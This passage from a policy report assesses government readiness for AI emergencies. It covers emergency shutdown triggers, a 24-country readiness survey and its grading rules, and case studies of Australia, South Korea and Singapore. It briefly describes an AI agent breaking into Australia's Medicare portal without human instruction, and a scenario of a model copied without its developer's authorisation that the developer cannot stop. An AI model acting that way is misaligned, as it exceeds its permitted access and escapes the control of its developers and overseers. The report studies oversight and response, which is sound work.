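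Sobel's amendment would usefully allow a minister to stop an AI system inside a data centre without closing the whole centre. In most cases, other customers could then keep operating. Parliament could require officials to try this before closing a data centre, make any order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it, and require ministers to publish their reasons afterwards. Officials and data-centre operators would also have to rehearse the procedure, since engineers may not be able to separate one customer's machines as quickly as legislators expect.

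The trigger for emergency powers is harder to write. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed three shutdown proposals before California and Congress in November 2026, none of them law, and found that all three assumed someone could recognise an imminent catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" test has the same weakness, because officials would have to forecast what the model would do. For the copy in England, they could use a factual test that requires the developer to confirm that the model is its own, that it did not authorise the copy and that it cannot stop the copy. Officials could establish all three facts within hours, before the model had hurt anyone. The test would fail if nobody could identify the developer or the developer refused to answer, so the law would need a second route, through a judge.

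## Readiness in 24 countries, with Australia, South Korea and Singapore as examples

In an AI emergency, most governments would be dealing with a model built in another country. They can usually test such a model only after its release, by buying access like any other customer. They may also hear about an incident late, as Australia did when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tips. If the model runs on servers in the United States, the Australian or Kenyan government cannot shut it down by issuing an order.

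A foreign government can also interrupt access to models. When the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to withdraw them. A ministry abroad that relied on such a model could lose it through no fault of its own.

Allies can fill part of the gap. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). A general warning like this helps organisations set priorities, but a government can't use it to identify which of its systems an agent has entered. Most countries also lack an alliance this close.

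### How the survey grades a country

The November 2026 survey by Qiao and colleagues compares 24 countries, including a few that do have leading developers.

| Income group | Countries |
|---|---|
| High income (13) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Upper-middle income (8) | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam |
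| Lower-middle and low income (3) | Egypt, Ethiopia, India |

The survey has six dimensions: institutions, technical testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These are divided into 22 indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no facts. Researchers looked for public evidence up to 31 August 2026, mainly in laws, official announcements and membership lists. A general cyber security law did not count unless it mentioned AI, and enforcement or exercises counted only if they had happened since the start of 2024.

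For each indicator, a country gets a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tier depends on which facts are true, not how many. Qiao and colleagues describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They do not combine the tiers into a national score or rank the countries.

To illustrate the rule for incident reporting, suppose an invented country, Norvia, has a web page for reporting AI incidents and a law that requires companies to report serious ones. Companies have reported two incidents, but the ministry has published nothing about them.

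| Fact | Norvia |
|---|---|
| 1. There is an official channel for reporting AI incidents | Yes |
| 2. The law requires some reports | Yes |
| 3. Reporting covers near misses | No |
| 4. Institutions have a formal way to share reports or notify the public | No |
| 5. Officials have published a record of receiving or handling a specific incident since 2024 | No |
| 6. Officials have responded to an incident in the country that appears in a public database | No |

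Tier S requires facts 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus either 3 or 6. Tier A requires 1, 2 and 5. A country is in tier B if it has at least one of 1, 2 and 4, or both 5 and 6. It is in tier C if it has only 5 or only 6. All other countries are in tier D. Norvia is therefore in tier B. If the ministry published a short notice about how it had handled one of the two incidents, Norvia would move up to tier A.

Norvia would also have been in tier B with the web page alone, so that tier is easy to reach. Tier A depends partly on luck, because a country that has had no incidents has none to publish. No tier strictly requires a country to collect near misses, although the indicator's name includes them. The survey's figure for incident and near-miss reporting therefore probably overstates how many governments would hear about a near miss.

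### Watching for risks and acting on them

The table gives some of the main results. The last column converts the published shares into approximate numbers of countries.

| Indicator | Share in tier S or A | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half | 11 |
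| Incident response and recovery | About 40% | 10 |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About a third | 8 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | About a quarter | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and control of deployment | About a fifth | 5 |

At least six of the countries with stable monitoring of risk signals lack equally stable arrangements for responding to an incident. Officials there might detect a risk without having decided who should deal with it.

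Part of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the grading rules. A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international standard word for word, joining the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. To reach tier A for deployment control, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a government with good legal powers but no occasion to use them would miss it. The low figure for deployment control therefore shows that few governments have taken such action, but some of the others may be able to.

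Fewer than 30% of the countries have stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. This is a serious weakness for governments that depend on foreign developers, because their first useful information will probably come from abroad. Health officials already rehearse this kind of cooperation. In April 2026, several countries used the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise to test how they would exchange information and move staff during an outbreak. Tier A for cross-border cooperation requires a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario.

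### Rich and poor countries

High-income countries were better prepared overall, especially in safety research, testing and specialised institutions. The upper-middle-income and poorest groups were both well behind, at similar levels. Upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and monitoring but were weaker on accountability and international cooperation. The poorest group was weakest in testing and accountability.

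The income groups support few conclusions beyond that. The poorest group has only three members, and one of them is India, whose large software industry makes it unlike most countries at its income level. The middle group includes China, which has several leading developers, so its results are a poor guide to Thailand or Mexico. The researchers counted EU rules separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single EU law can raise the results of three of the 13 rich countries.

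Money probably matters most for testing, which needs specialists, computers and years of steady funding. Naming a contact for incident reports costs very little, so a poor country could do it as well as a rich one.

### How far to trust the survey

Qiao and colleagues checked whether arrangements exist, but not whether they work. Many of the rules for tiers S and A require a record of real action, but a single record is often enough. For example, a country can reach tier A for incident response with an emergency plan that covers AI, an agreement between agencies and one exercise, even if the exercise went badly.

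Relying on public evidence also makes secretive governments look less prepared than they are. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that none exists. They chose the 24 countries partly because enough information about them was available, and they warn against applying the findings to other countries. Countries that publish little about AI are probably less prepared on average, so readiness worldwide is likely to be lower than in these 24.

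The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, although one of the three co-leads works at Cambridge. The group was therefore grading its own government and that government's rivals. It published the rule for every tier, so critics can check the grades. Bias in the choice of indicators is harder to check. Giving credit for public registers of AI systems favours China, which has them, while giving credit for testers' published attacks on models favours Britain and the United States. A different team might have given the same countries quite different profiles without making factual errors.

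For countries without leading developers, the most important omission is access to foreign companies' models and engineers. None of the 130 facts covers whether a government can examine a model before release or reach the engineers at night. A country could do well on most indicators and still depend on a developer's goodwill for both.

### Australia: a regulator on the way

Australia's AI Safety Institute is supposed to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute is not a regulator. In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government had not created one regulator for all AI because the technology would be embedded in "every single part of our economy", as reported in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust,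 minister says* (2026). The government was instead reviewing existing laws field by field. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* lists reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical device software, among others.

That approach suits a hospital diagnostic tool, which a health regulator can judge by its effect on patients. It was poorly suited to the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because no one had offered that agent to Australians as a product.

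The government changed course on 10 November. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reported that a new regulator would hold every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country to standards set in law. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior". The government plans to impose fines but has not said how large they would be. These duties were not yet law in early December, and according to Information Age, the government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

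A reporting duty would have cut only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have made it report by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Only better monitoring by OpenAI, or by the agency that runs the portal, could have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it.

The government's procedures added to the delay. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency's cyber team treated it as one. Staff triaged the message on a Friday, began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department, found that the government had well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity but had not designed them to identify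 novel incidents like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider policy implications early. The prime minister has accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations, including one to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline.

The inquiry also looked beyond cyber security. Australia's crisis framework, like Britain's risk register, gives each type of hazard a lead agency. PM&C concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many hazards, so all of these agencies need to reassess their risks and response plans. The Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future Horizon 2 of the Australian Cyber Security Strategy* promises an expanded national exercise programme, which will give them some chance to practise. The programme is part of an additional A$89.3 million of spending over four years.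 It covers cyber security in general, so officials would have to add a scenario in which an AI agent breaks into a system without human instruction.

Of the protections Australia can provide without anyone's permission, strengthening its own systems is the easiest. The Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for government bodies, warns that frontier AI creates a "vulnerability storm" for organisations with old software and poor security habits. The inquiry recommends retiring old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet. These measures work against any intruder, including a criminal, a misdirected agent or one of the foreign governments that Australia's cyber agency accused of using AI to hack networks (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026).

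Australians disagree about how to gain influence over the developers. The inquiry wants the government to encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, explicitly to increase its leverage, and to explore exchanging staff with them. Local technology companies told a Senate committee in October that this was not enough. They want Australia to build its own AI capability instead of relying solely on American companies that train models there, according to Hendry's *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (2026). These companies would benefit from the government contracts they are asking for, but they are right that Australia depends on foreign companies. Experts cited in International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) warn about limited investment in supercomputers and reliance on foreign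 cloud platforms.

Officials could inspect a data centre on Australian soil and, with the right law, shut it down, but a government that has courted an investor may hesitate to penalise that investor. A domestic model could keep public services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, though it would not stop a foreign agent from attacking them. Public computing power might be the most useful investment for safety, because the institute could use it to test open-weight models without needing a developer's cooperation.

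### South Korea: a law with a high threshold

South Korea has a stronger AI industry than most countries outside the United States and China. Companies such as Naver and LG train their own large models, and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need. In theory the government could threaten to withhold that memory, but withholding it would hurt two of the country's most important companies and take far too long to affect an emergency.

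The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the government a more practical tool. A decree sets the threshold for the Act's safety duties at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact.

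The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a company that can afford to train such a model. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until late January 2027. Unlike New York's law and the European Code, the act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. OpenAI could have a good internal system for handling incidents and still wait a month to report one to the South Korean government.

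South Korea has already restricted a foreign AI service under a different law. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there after the privacy regulator found problems with its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. Downloads resumed about two months later.

This episode shows the weakness of the compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, with 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the Korean threshold, so the act's duties for the largest models would not have applied to it. Privacy law gave officials some influence because DeepSeek wanted Korean customers, but that kind of pressure takes weeks to work.

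South Korea also has an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 within a state research institute. Its staff can test Korean models with the developers' help, and foreign models once they are on sale or available to download. The act does not require foreign developers to give the institute a model before release, so South Korea is in much the same position as Britain on early access, but has less influence over the companies.

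### Singapore: guidance for agents and shared testing

Singapore has no general AI law and has concentrated on practical guidance and testing. On 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's act took effect, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to assess risks before they deploy an agent, limit the tools and data the agent can reach, and have a person approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It also warns that automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right, could turn this approval into a formality.

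If a bank follows this advice and lets an agent read accounts but not move money, a misunderstood instruction does less damage. Qiao and colleagues place a country in tier B on that indicator if it has an official document about agents. Tier A also requires human oversight or limits on agents' permissions, and a regulator that has acted on a specific agent product, for example by issuing a warning.

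The framework helps most with agents that organisations in Singapore choose to use. It would have made little difference in a case like the Medicare breach, where the agent belonged to a foreign developer and the victim had never agreed to deal with it and was protected only by the security of its own website.

Singapore has done more to test AI than to regulate it. The government opened a sandbox for evaluating generative AI in October 2023, and in 2024 it made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute led an exercise in which members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. It then led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in the network's 2025 exercise on agents, while Britain led those on cyber security.

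This is a sensible speciality for a small country. Developers do much of their testing in English, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that local testers know better. Singapore can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission. However, the language exercise provided little information about the most dangerous abilities, and Singapore cannot find out what an unreleased American model can do unless the company or a partner government shares that information.

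Singapore, which has many data centres, is better placed than Britain to stop an attack that runs on its own territory. Under its Cybersecurity Act, officials investigating a serious cyber incident can order the owner of an affected computer to take remedial steps, such as disconnecting it from a network. Parliament did not write this power with AI in mind, but it would probably cover an AI agent breaking into other organisations' systems, whatever the agent's motive. A copied model that had not yet attacked anyone would be a harder case. If the agent were running on servers abroad, Singapore would need help from the agent's developer or the country hosting the servers.
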